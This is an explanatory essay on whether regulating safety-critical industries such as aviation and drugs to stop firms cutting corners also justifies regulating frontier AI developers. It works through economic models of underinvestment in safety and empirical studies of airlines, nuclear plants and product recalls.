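# Should safety-critical industries be regulated to stop firms cutting corners, and does the same argument hold for AI?

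## What is the argument for regulating dangerous industries?

In the United States, an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. A drug company cannot market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trials and approved it. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models mostly need no such approval. People now draw on this contrast when they debate AI policy. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which new models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues for FAA-style testing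 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants an approval system like the FDA's, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

The administration chose a lighter course than Hassett's idea, which met resistance from the technology industry and other parts of the White House, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, quotes a clause stating that the order's section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

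Ten days after the order, the government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* treats the episode as a symptom of ad hoc governance. The White House also finalized a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month that it had not released the text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys. But the California and New York laws do not let regulators pause a model's deployment, as Posner points out in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*.

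Governments regulate dangerous industries partly because firms left to the market may cut corners, meaning that they spend less on preventing harm than would be worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted. A firm can do this while obeying every law and believing that its product is safe. Cornell, Noll and Weingast (1976), in *Safety Regulation*, an economic study of the American agencies for product and workplace safety, traced public concern with safety to two motives. One is efficiency, the idea that society should prevent an accident whenever prevention costs less than the damage. The other is fairness, because accidents concentrate their losses on relatively few people, and a society may accept some inefficiency to spare them.

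### The argument in four premises

The argument for regulating a dangerous industry, and for extending the same treatment to AI, runs as follows.

1. The product can cause serious harm.
2. The firm does not bear all of that harm, or buyers cannot see the danger.
3. Rules can improve the firm's conduct at an acceptable cost.
4. Advanced AI resembles the regulated products in these respects.

Each premise can fail while the others stand, and different evidence bears on each.

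The potential for serious harm is easiest to check in an industry with a history, because crashes, poisonings and road deaths leave records. A new product has a short record or none, so the evidence has to come from tests, near misses and reasoning about what the product could do. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure could kill people or cause significant property damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that the most capable AI models meet this definition in some of the settings where people deploy them. The evidence also varies with the kind of harm. Amodei treats the danger to computer security as demonstrated, citing the ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to threaten critical systems, but writes only that biological risks "may soon follow". Tests showing that a model gives an attacker little help beyond what other tools already provide would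 count against the claim that AI could cause serious harm, as would long and wide use with few serious accidents.

The premise about who bears the harm covers two separate problems, and a case from the 1970s shows both. Life Science Products, a company in Hopewell, Virginia, made a toxic chemical called Kepone. Its discharges went through the town's sewers into the James River, contaminating the whole estuary and causing large losses to the fishing industries there. Inside the plant, unsafe practices left many workers severely ill. The fishermen had no dealings with the company, so their losses were an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. The workers did have an agreement with the company, so the economic case for protecting them depends largely on whether they knew what they were breathing. If the company knew more than they did, the problem was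 information asymmetry, which means that the seller (or here the employer) knows more about a danger than the other side or the regulator does. Cornell and colleagues, who describe the case, use "safety regulation" only for risks to the parties to a transaction and class risks to outsiders as environmental. The debate over AI covers both kinds of risk, including harm to outsiders such as a hospital whose computers fail after an AI-assisted attack, even if it never bought anything from the model's developer.

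One can test this premise by comparing what a firm stands to lose from an accident, through lawsuits, insurance and lost sales, with what everyone loses. The premise would fail for a product that harmed only its buyers, if those buyers had complete and free information. Cornell and colleagues show that hazardous goods would then sell at a discount that exactly covered the risk, so a firm would profit by removing any hazard that cost less to prevent than to suffer. Real buyers seldom have anything close to complete information. But even where the premise holds, it shows only that firms have an incentive to skimp on safety. Whether they act on it is a separate factual question, since a firm may spend heavily on safety to protect its name or because its engineers insist.

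Researchers test whether rules work by comparing accidents and costs before and after a rule, or between inspected and uninspected firms. Rules can also delay products or keep them off the market. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against drug-style approval, argues that any safety evaluation must count delayed benefits, such as lives that faster diagnosis would have saved. Amodei favours binding rules but accepts the point, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. Rules can even reduce safety. If a standard covers one product but not its rivals, it raises that product's price, and buyers may switch to something more dangerous.

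Such evidence is hard to interpret because governments often write safety rules before anyone knows how large a hazard is. If the hazard later proves mild, the rule will look wasteful, much as fire insurance does in a year without a fire. Cornell and colleagues therefore doubt that citizens would stop wanting protection because of after-the-fact tallies of costs and benefits. One reply is that this reasoning, if used freely, would excuse almost any rule. A fairer test is whether the rule made sense given what people knew at the time, and whether the regulator revised it as they learned more.

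### What a frontier AI model is

The remaining premise, that AI resembles the regulated products, depends on what a regulator would be regulating. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models count changes as the technology advances. A model is a very large collection of numerical parameters. Its developer trains it by using software to adjust these numbers repeatedly to fit huge quantities of text, images and other data. The finished model can write, program, answer questions and handle many tasks that nobody specified in advance, and other firms build products on it. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from a British research body, gives search engines, office software and language tutors as examples. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies, including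 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete at the frontier.

A model can cause harm at three stages. The first is training, when its parameters already need protection from thieves, who could run a stolen copy without the developer's safeguards. The second is internal use, when the developer's staff use the model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Amodei writes that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. A flaw in an unreleased model could therefore pass into the systems that train the next one. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally wary of new regulation but finds it practical, in principle, to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors. However, Lorica worries about who would set the criteria.

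A developer can release a model to the public in several ways. It can offer the model through a website or programming interface while keeping the parameters on its own computers, which lets it change or withdraw the model later. It can limit access to selected users at first, as Anthropic did when it shared Mythos with more than 40 organizations so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. It can also publish the parameters, creating an open-weight model that anyone can run or modify. A rule that took effect only at release would not cover training or internal use.

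Some critics would regulate none of these stages, because they think governments should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying technology. Lorica's own default is to apply existing law sector by sector. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, answers that developers can do things their customers cannot, such as altering the training data or teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Aviation divides responsibility similarly. Manufacturers must build planes to a standard, airlines must maintain them, and pilots must fly them competently. This argument is persuasive for dangers that originate in the model, but less so for dangers that come from the setting, as when an agency lets an unreliable system decide who receives welfare benefits.

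A frontier model doesn't have to resemble an airliner or a drug in every way for the argument for regulation to apply to it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) that AI models are not pharmaceuticals. That is true, but the difference weakens the argument only if it affects the size of the harm, who bears it, or whether rules can reduce it.

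Some differences between AI and other safety-critical industries do affect whether rules can work. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, point to the difficulty of defining the regulated product, deep uncertainty about what harms to expect, and risks that may be transmissible. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that capabilities change so quickly that what an audit before release must assess keeps changing, and that experts disagree more over what to measure in AI than over the endpoint of a clinical trial or an airworthiness standard. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticises current proposals for concentrating on how systems perform on tests and neglecting how they behave once people use them. These problems don't suggest that AI is harmless or that its developers pay for all the damage they might do, but they do suggest that a regulator could find the first two premises true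 of AI and still lack a dependable way to act on them. Tests would do much to provide one if their results reliably predicted behaviour after release and stayed valid from one version of a model to the next.

### Three claims that need separate support

Advocates and critics often conflate three claims: that firms underinvest in safety, that government should act, and that government should copy a particular regime such as drug approval. Cornell and colleagues had already split the case for safety standards into two judgments, that products would not be "safe enough" without intervention and that standards are the most effective way to intervene. In the AI debate, all three claims need to be kept separate.

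Someone can believe that AI companies underinvest in safety and still oppose government action because they expect officials to do worse. The Center for Data Innovation, for instance, argues that technical decisions inevitably become political once release depends on government permission. People can also favour government action for reasons of fairness, without believing that firms underinvest, because the question of who bears the losses would remain even if firms spent the efficient amount on prevention.

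Arguments for regulation most often fail to explain why government action should take one particular form. Amodei calls cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI at its current stage, but the United States regulates the three differently. The FAA certifies aircraft designs and the FDA requires clinical trials, while car makers themselves declare that their vehicles meet federal standards. A reader who accepts the analogy would still have to choose among these methods. The research organization AI Now Institute (2024) studied the FDA in detail and recommended it as a source of lessons, not as a road map. The essay against an "FDA for AI" condemns approval before release as a probable violation of free speech, but it accepts a good deal of other government activity and supports voluntary testing, technical standards, information-sharing and rapid response to concrete threats.

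Evidence for one of these claims therefore gives limited support to the others. Proof that an AI company had skipped important tests would support the claim that AI companies underinvest in safety, but it would add little to the case for clinical-trial rules. Similarly, the FDA's failings do not show that AI companies spend enough on safety.

### The tools of regulation

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It influences a firm beforehand only through the prospect of paying, which is a weaker influence if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award. The other main tools do not require a victim to sue, and several are forms of ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before harm occurs.

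Disclosure rules require a firm to publish what it knows about a product's hazards or about its own safety procedures, and leave others to decide how to respond. Standards go further by specifying what a product must contain or achieve, such as how well a car must protect its occupants in a crash. A standard can also put the burden of proof on the firm. Nuclear operators, for example, must demonstrate that certain risks stay below preset thresholds. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites one researcher who recommends the same principle for AI developers.

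Regulators need a way to establish that products meet a standard. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product complies and the regulator checks afterwards, whereas prior approval bars the firm from selling until the regulator agrees. The FDA uses a demanding form of prior approval called approval regulation, in which the firm must test the product and the regulator may refuse its release based on the results. The aviation equivalent is type certification, in which a regulator finds that an aircraft design meets safety requirements. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites type certification as a precedent for refusing to take a manufacturer's word.

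Officials inspect premises, products or records, and the effect of an inspection depends on the agency's enforcement powers. According to Cornell and colleagues, an FDA inspector who found rats in an American food plant in the 1970s had to persuade a government attorney to prosecute, and the company paid a fine only if the case succeeded. An inspector from the workplace safety agency could fine the same plant virtually on the spot.

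Incident reporting requires firms to tell a regulator about accidents and, in many systems, near misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes to safety engineers the belief behind this requirement, that organizations can often anticipate and avoid catastrophes by learning from the smaller failures that come first. A recall withdraws or repairs a product already in use, often because such reports have revealed a defect that earlier tests missed. An AI developer can similarly withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, because users keep the copies they have downloaded.

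## Why would a firm spend too little on safety?

In the standard economic model of accidents, which Shavell (2002) sets out in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, a firm chooses an amount x to spend on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident. If an accident would cause harm L, the expected harm is p(x)L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that bears only a share s of the harm instead minimises x + s·p(x)L.

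### The model in numbers

Suppose that an accident would cause $100 million of harm and that the firm can choose among four levels of care.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Cost to a firm bearing 60% of harm | Cost to a firm bearing 30% of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $6m | **$3m** |
| $2m | 5% | $5m | $7m | **$5m** | $3.5m |
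| $4m | 2% | $2m | **$6m** | $5.2m | $4.6m |
| $8m | 1% | $1m | $9m | $8.6m | $8.3m |

Society does best when the firm spends $4 million. Raising spending on care from $2 million to $4 million removes $3 million of expected harm. But a firm that bears 60% of the harm would save only $1.8 million by spending the extra $2 million, so it stops at $2 million. Cutting corners in this way gains the firm $0.2 million and loses everyone else $1.2 million. A firm that bears 30% of the harm spends nothing, because the first $2 million of care would save it only $1.5 million.

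In this example, a firm that bore slightly more than two-thirds of the harm would choose the right level, but only because it has just four options. If a firm can adjust its care in small steps, it should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. A firm that bears 60% of the harm stops sooner, when the last dollar still prevents about $1.67 of expected harm.

A firm bears less than 100% of the harm from an accident whenever some of that harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on other people and the firm doesn't pay for it. In Shavell's simplest case, the victims are strangers with no legal claim, so the firm takes no care, because care would cost it money and bring it no benefit. Most real firms bear some of the harm themselves, since an accident can cost them equipment, staff or sales. Courts can increase the firm's share by making it pay for harm to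 others, but only up to what it can afford.

An externality also makes the product too cheap. In one of Shavell's examples, converted to dollars, a product costs $10 to make, plus $2 for taking care, and still causes strangers $3 of expected harm. If the firm doesn't pay for that harm, competition brings the price down to $12. A customer who values the product at $13 will buy it, although it costs society $15. Even if a safety standard secured the right level of care, people would still buy too much of the product, because its price would leave out the remaining harm.

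### Buyers who cannot see the danger

Fully informed customers would reward a firm for removing hazards. Shavell gives the example of a product that costs $10 to make and exposes its buyer to $9 of expected losses. Spending $2 on care reduces those losses to $3. An informed buyer chooses the careful version despite its higher price, because its full cost is $15, compared with $19 for the careless one. But if buyers cannot tell the two apart, they see only prices of $12 and $10, and the careful firm cannot recover its $2.

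Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, likens this outcome to the "lemons" problem (a lemon is American slang for a bad car), which comes from Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*. In Akerlof's numerical example, restated in dollars, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so trade would benefit everyone. But only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $1,000, owners keep any car worth more than that to them. The cars on offer are then worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. At $600, the average car on offer is worth only $450 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

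In Akerlof's model, car owners cannot change the quality of their cars, whereas a manufacturer decides how safe to make its product. If buyers cannot see the danger, they will not pay extra for a safer version, so the manufacturer may never make it, even if the market survives. Akerlof also explains that when buyers judge a product by the average for its type, one seller's improvement raises the reputation of the whole group, so a conscientious firm shares the reward with its rivals.

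Buyers don't automatically get the safety information they lack. Cornell and colleagues point out that a firm has no incentive to advertise its product's dangers, particularly if its competitors stay silent. An independent tester can sell the information, but its customers can pass it on to friends for free, so testers do less testing than buyers would collectively be willing to pay for. Buyers can learn from experience about cheap goods that they buy often and that can do them little harm, but they learn much less that way about a product that they buy once a decade and that could kill them.

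Geistfeld finds it puzzling that competition rarely pushes firms to disclose their safety records. In theory, the safest firm gains by disclosing, the next safest must then disclose to avoid suspicion, and so on until buyers treat silence as a sign of danger. Geistfeld suggests that buyers may overreact to any mention of risk, in which case even the safest firm would do better to say nothing.

Buyers' ignorance does not always lead to too little safety. Shavell sees no general reason to expect people to underestimate risks rather than overestimate them, and notes that they may exaggerate vivid dangers such as air crashes. Geistfeld is more convinced that people underestimate most product risks, because they use a product hundreds of times without incident and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Insurance can weaken demand for safety even among people who know the risks. If a health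 insurer pays for injuries and charges customers the same premium whatever they buy, they have less reason to pay more for a safer product.

### Competition between firms

Competition can lead firms to take less care than they would if they decided together. Suppose two firms each choose whether to be careful or cut corners. In each cell below, the first number is firm A's profit and the second is firm B's.

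| | Firm B is careful | Firm B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Firm A cuts corners** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If firm B is careful, firm A earns 7 by cutting corners and 5 by being careful. If firm B cuts corners, firm A earns 3 by doing the same and 2 by being careful. Cutting corners is therefore better for firm A whatever firm B does, and the same is true for firm B. Both cut corners and earn 3 each, though each would have earned 5 if both had been careful.

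Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) defines it as a situation where each player has a choice that is best for him whatever the other does, but that hurts the other player more than it helps the one who makes it. The paper's opening example is ice hockey, where most professionals at the time played without helmets. One player told *Newsweek* in 1969 that it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't because the other players didn't. He said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear a helmet.

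A common rule works in the same way for the two firms. A fine of more than 2 for cutting corners would make care the better choice for each, and if both complied, neither would pay it. A promise would not be enough, because each firm would still gain by breaking it. Schelling shows that in a larger industry, a big enough group of firms can sometimes profit from restraint even if others refuse to join. The firms outside the group do even better, which makes it hard to hold together. Some models of a race between AI developers have a similar structure.

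The game's payoffs are profits, and a rule that raises both firms' profits isn't necessarily good for anyone else. After lead paint turned up on toys from China, large importers asked the American product-safety regulator for more regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards this as corporate welfare, because the rules reassured customers who might otherwise have paid more for toys from manufacturers with better safety records.

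The payoffs also hold only if cutting corners wins business. If buyers were informed, as in Shavell's $15 and $19 example, a careless firm would lose customers to its competitors instead. A lack of competition would not in itself make products dangerous either. Geistfeld explains that a monopolist with well-informed customers earns more by selling them a safe product at a high price than by skimping on safety. Competition therefore reduces safety when the harm falls on outsiders or buyers cannot see it.

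### Short horizons and misjudged disasters

A firm can also spend too little even when its owners would suffer from the accident. One reason is that the people who decide on safety spending may expect to leave before it happens. Suppose the firm in the first table would pay for all $100 million of harm, the accident is equally likely in each of the next ten years, and the manager expects to leave after three. A manager who ignores everything after that date counts only 30% of the expected harm and so spends nothing, like the firm that bears 30%.

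Some evidence suggests that managers think this way about spending in general. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and asked what their companies might do if they were about to miss an earnings target. About 80% of those who answered would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if it meant a small sacrifice in value. Only 8% would alter accounting assumptions. More than three-quarters agreed that managers' concern for their outside reputation helped explain why they wanted to meet targets, whereas about 40% said the same of bonuses. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Executives seem to worry more about their careers than their bonuses, although they may also find it easier to admit to worrying about their careers.

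In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared American workplace injury records with company accounts. They found that firms that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts had higher injury rates than firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Their summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), gives the difference as roughly 12%, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a range of 5% to 15% after statistical controls. The higher rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, as one would expect if managers were cutting back on safety to meet forecasts. This is a correlation, and firms that only just meet forecasts may differ from others in ways the controls miss.

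Financial markets do not always work against safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, find lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, and those firms are more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to safety. Analysts may watch a company closely enough to discourage neglect in ordinary times, while their forecasts still tempt managers to cut corners when earnings might fall short.

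Managers may also misjudge how likely a disaster is. If a manager believes that accidents are only 30% as likely as they really are, the effect in the model is again the same as bearing 30% of the harm. Experience does little to correct this belief when disasters are rare. A plant with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has an 82% chance of going twenty years without one, and a plant with twice that risk still has a 67% chance. Twenty years without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a plant is the safer kind. Geistfeld makes a similar point about consumers, who could take a very long time to notice that a product's risk of injury had doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

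The psychological research that Geistfeld reviews concerns consumers, so applying it to managers is an inference. Managers have engineers and incident data that consumers lack, but nobody has a long record for a new technology. If managers do underestimate the probability of an accident, holding the firm responsible for all the harm will not correct the mistake, because they will still expect to pay too little. They need better information about the risk, or a rule that doesn't depend on their estimate of it.

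### How markets can respond

Defenders of light regulation rely on market remedies. These work through people who deal with the firm, such as customers and employees, so they give little protection to strangers who live downstream of a factory.

**Reputation** can make honesty profitable when a firm hopes to sell to the same people again. Klein and Leffler (1981) work out the conditions for this in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. Buyers must know which firm made the product, learn when it has cheated them, and be able to take their business elsewhere. The price must also include a premium over the cost of making a good product. If competition has removed that premium, an honest firm earns nothing extra from future sales and has nothing to lose by cheating. The future profits from the premium must be worth more than the one-time gain from selling a bad product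 as a good one.

Reputation is a stronger deterrent to cheating when customers buy more often. With an interest rate of 5% and a product that customers replace every year, Klein and Leffler's condition implies that a firm will stay honest if one round of cheating would earn less than 21 times the profit from one round of honest sales. If customers replace the product every ten years, the limit falls to about 2.6 times. These figures assume that every customer hears about the cheating before the next purchase. Customers may learn about a bad hamburger that quickly, but not about a chemical that causes cancer decades later. How severely customers and investors punish unsafe firms in practice is a separate empirical question.

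**Warranties** move the loss back to the firm. If sellers promised to cover every injury, the careless firm in Shavell's example would have to charge $19 and the careful one $15, so buyers could find the safer product by looking for the lower price. They could also infer that a firm refusing to offer a warranty was careless. This works only if the seller can pay and buyers value the promise. Shavell gives the example of customers who don't know that electric pencil sharpeners can throw off splinters. They won't pay for cover against splinters, so no firm offers it or has a reason to prevent the injuries. A full warranty can also make users careless, and money cannot compensate someone who has died. Geistfeld adds that buyers can often insure themselves against injury more cheaply than the seller can, since a health insurer doesn't have to establish which product caused a broken arm. Buyers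 may then sensibly prefer a cheaper product without a warranty, even if it is less safe.

**Private certification** replaces the buyer's judgement with an expert's. The Cato Institute cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products such as electrical goods, and the organisations that certify food as kosher. It argues that certified and uncertified goods can sell side by side at different prices, so that only buyers who want the evidence pay for it. For this to work, buyers must trust the certifier, care enough to pay, and be able to tell one producer's goods from another's, which they can't do when crops from many anonymous producers are mixed together. Cato concedes that makers of food supplements have not developed rigorous private testing, even though supplements need no approval before sale.

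**Wage premiums** for dangerous work give employers a reason to protect their staff. Kip Viscusi and Ted Gayer (Regulation, 2002) report that American workers in jobs of average risk received about $600 a year for accepting an additional 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death. An employer with 10,000 such workers would pay $6 million a year in extra wages, and on average one worker a year would die from the added risk. The employer would profit from removing the hazard if that cost less than $6 million a year. But workers can demand the premium only if they know about the danger and have other jobs to go to. Viscusi and Gayer accept that the mechanism may fail for poorly understood health hazards, which would include the Kepone that poisoned workers in Virginia.

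### When safety is excessive

In the same model, a firm can also spend too much on safety. In the first table, raising care from $4 million to $8 million halves the chance of an accident, but it costs another $4 million and prevents only $1 million of expected harm. Spending $4 million is therefore better than spending $8 million, even though accidents are more likely.

Firms may spend too much on safety even when no regulator requires it. Buyers who exaggerate a danger will pay for protection that isn't worth its cost. Shavell adds that firms may take excessive precautions if they fear a court will wrongly find them negligent, as when doctors order needless tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. Geistfeld doubts that governments should regulate to make products less safe when buyers overvalue safety, given the cost of running such a system.

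Regulators can also require too much spending on safety. According to figures that the Cato Institute reproduces from Viscusi's work, a 1980 rule on unvented space heaters cost about $200,000 per life saved, while a 1987 limit on workplace exposure to formaldehyde cost $78 billion per life saved. Cato values saving a life at about $9 million, based on wage premiums for risky jobs. These figures leave out benefits such as avoided illness, but Viscusi and Gayer argue that those benefits alone cannot explain such large gaps.

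Whether an over-strict rule is worse than no rule depends on how little the firm would spend on safety without it. In the first table, a rule requiring $8 million of care would bring the total cost to society to $9 million. That is worse than having no rule if the firm bears 60% of the harm, when the total would be $7 million, but better if the firm bears 30%, when the total would be $10 million.

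## Do firms cut corners in practice, and does inspection change that?

Researchers can rarely observe how much a firm spends on safety, let alone how much it ought to spend, so they count accidents and injuries and check whether the numbers change when a firm runs short of money, faces new competition or is inspected. They also measure how many customers a firm loses after an accident and how far its share price falls, since a firm that expects large losses has less reason to cut corners.

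### Airlines short of money

If financial pressure leads firms to skimp on safety, airlines should have more accidents after years of low profit. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. The study compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. It used the previous year's margin because a crash can reduce profits in the year it happens. It also allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and industry-wide changes over time.

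Rose found that an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The margin of error on this estimate just includes zero, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. That counts against the explanation that some airlines have good managers who both make money and prevent accidents.

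The effect seems to come mainly from small and medium-sized airlines. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the six largest, although the accident data were too sparse to prove that size matters. The difference was clearer in data on incidents, which are hazardous events that stopped short of an accident. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At the largest, reported incidents rose with profits, which is hard to interpret because airlines have some discretion over what they report. Rose suggests that large airlines may differ because they can borrow more easily in a bad year, or because the FAA watches them more closely.

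These results show that safety varies with firms' finances, which doesn't prove that firms spend too little on it. An airline could overspend in good years and spend the right amount in bad ones. But flying is no less dangerous after a poor year, so an airline whose precautions rise and fall with its profits probably isn't weighing their cost against the harm they prevent.

Brigham Young University reports that a later study by Madsen, covering 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, found accidents most likely when profits were close to the airline's target. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Rose's results suggest that the airlines doing worst financially would have the most accidents, but Madsen's are closer to those of Caskey and Ozel, who found the highest injury rates at firms that only just met forecasts.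 One possible explanation is that managers can reach a target by trimming maintenance only if they are slightly short of it.

### Competition in air travel and nuclear power

In 1978 the United States began to remove government control of airline fares and routes, but kept the FAA's safety rules. Accidents became rarer, although critics had feared that price competition would force airlines to skimp on safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a survey of the research, reports that accidents per million flights fell by 54% between the decade before deregulation and the decade after. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

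Flying had been getting safer since the 1950s, so accident rates after deregulation should be compared with that trend. Rose detected no departure from it, although rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, whereas they should have become relatively more common if airlines had neglected maintenance. In a sample of 42 jet engines that Rose describes, airlines waited longer between maintenance visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. The airlines seem to have found savings that did not reduce safety, so a cut in maintenance spending does not by itself prove that a firm is cutting corners.

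The record of airlines that entered the market after 1978 is less clear. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was about 1 in 870,000 on 19 new airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But the deaths on the new airlines came from only three accidents, each on a different airline. Studies that count all accidents, which are more numerous, mostly find the new airlines no worse than established ones, and one finds that they had half as many accidents.

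From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity in competitive markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that were not sold, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) explains that managers in a competitive market have a reason to avoid incidents because they can lead to costly shutdowns.

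Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reworked the analysis for one main measure of safety, unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller improvement, which they could not distinguish from chance once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that safety got worse.

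However, emergency shutdowns cost the owner money immediately. No American reactor melted down in those years, so the data cannot show whether owners took enough care to prevent a disaster whose costs would fall mostly on other people.

### How markets punish accidents

Customers and investors could discipline a careless firm even without a regulator. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, looked for this effect after 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. According to Rose's survey, an airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day after a crash with passengers on board, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

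That is roughly $30 million in today's money, which is small compared with the harm. The Cato Institute uses a value of about $9 million per life, and at that value a crash that killed 100 people would cause about $900 million of harm, not counting the aircraft. The comparison somewhat understates what airlines pay, because they insure against most of the direct costs and their premiums before the crash already reflect some of the risk. In another study in Rose's survey, premium increases after a crash account for an estimated third to a half of the fall in share value when the pilot was at fault.

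Passengers reacted weakly to crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman found little or no loss of demand after crashes that happened before deregulation. For 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, they estimated a total loss of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly in the first two months, but the statistical evidence for any loss was weak. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the lost demand at about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. This is well above the average fall in share value, so either investors underestimated the damage or the estimate is too high.

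Aircraft makers can suffer more, but it is hard to separate investors' reaction to a crash from their reaction to the government's response. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its share value in four days, and another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. After another DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, the company's shares moved in line with the market. About a third of passengers who would have booked DC-10 flights avoided them for the first two weeks, but bookings were within 10% of normal by the eighth week. Rose suspects that investors in 1979 were reacting more to the FAA's intervention than to damage to the company's reputation.

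Evidence from product recalls initially suggested a much stronger penalty. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, concluded that recalls cost shareholders in drug and car companies far more than the direct expense of destroying or repairing the products. If so, firms have a strong financial reason to avoid defects. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence that they affected the makers' share prices. Their criticism does not apply to the drug results, so the case for a large market penalty is stronger for drugs than for cars.

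Even a substantial reputational penalty may not make firms take enough care. Jovanovic, in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, uses recall data and share-price reactions to estimate a model in which buyers treat a recall as a sign of low effort. In this model, reputation accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value, yet society gets only 26% of the benefit it would get if firms made the ideal effort. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and on the kind of share-price evidence that Hoffer and colleagues dispute.

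### What inspections change

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones would make inspections look harmful, because inspectors often visit places that have just had an accident or a complaint. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit would make inspections look more helpful than they are, because injury rates usually fall after a spike whether or not anyone inspects. Selecting workplaces for inspection at random avoids both problems.

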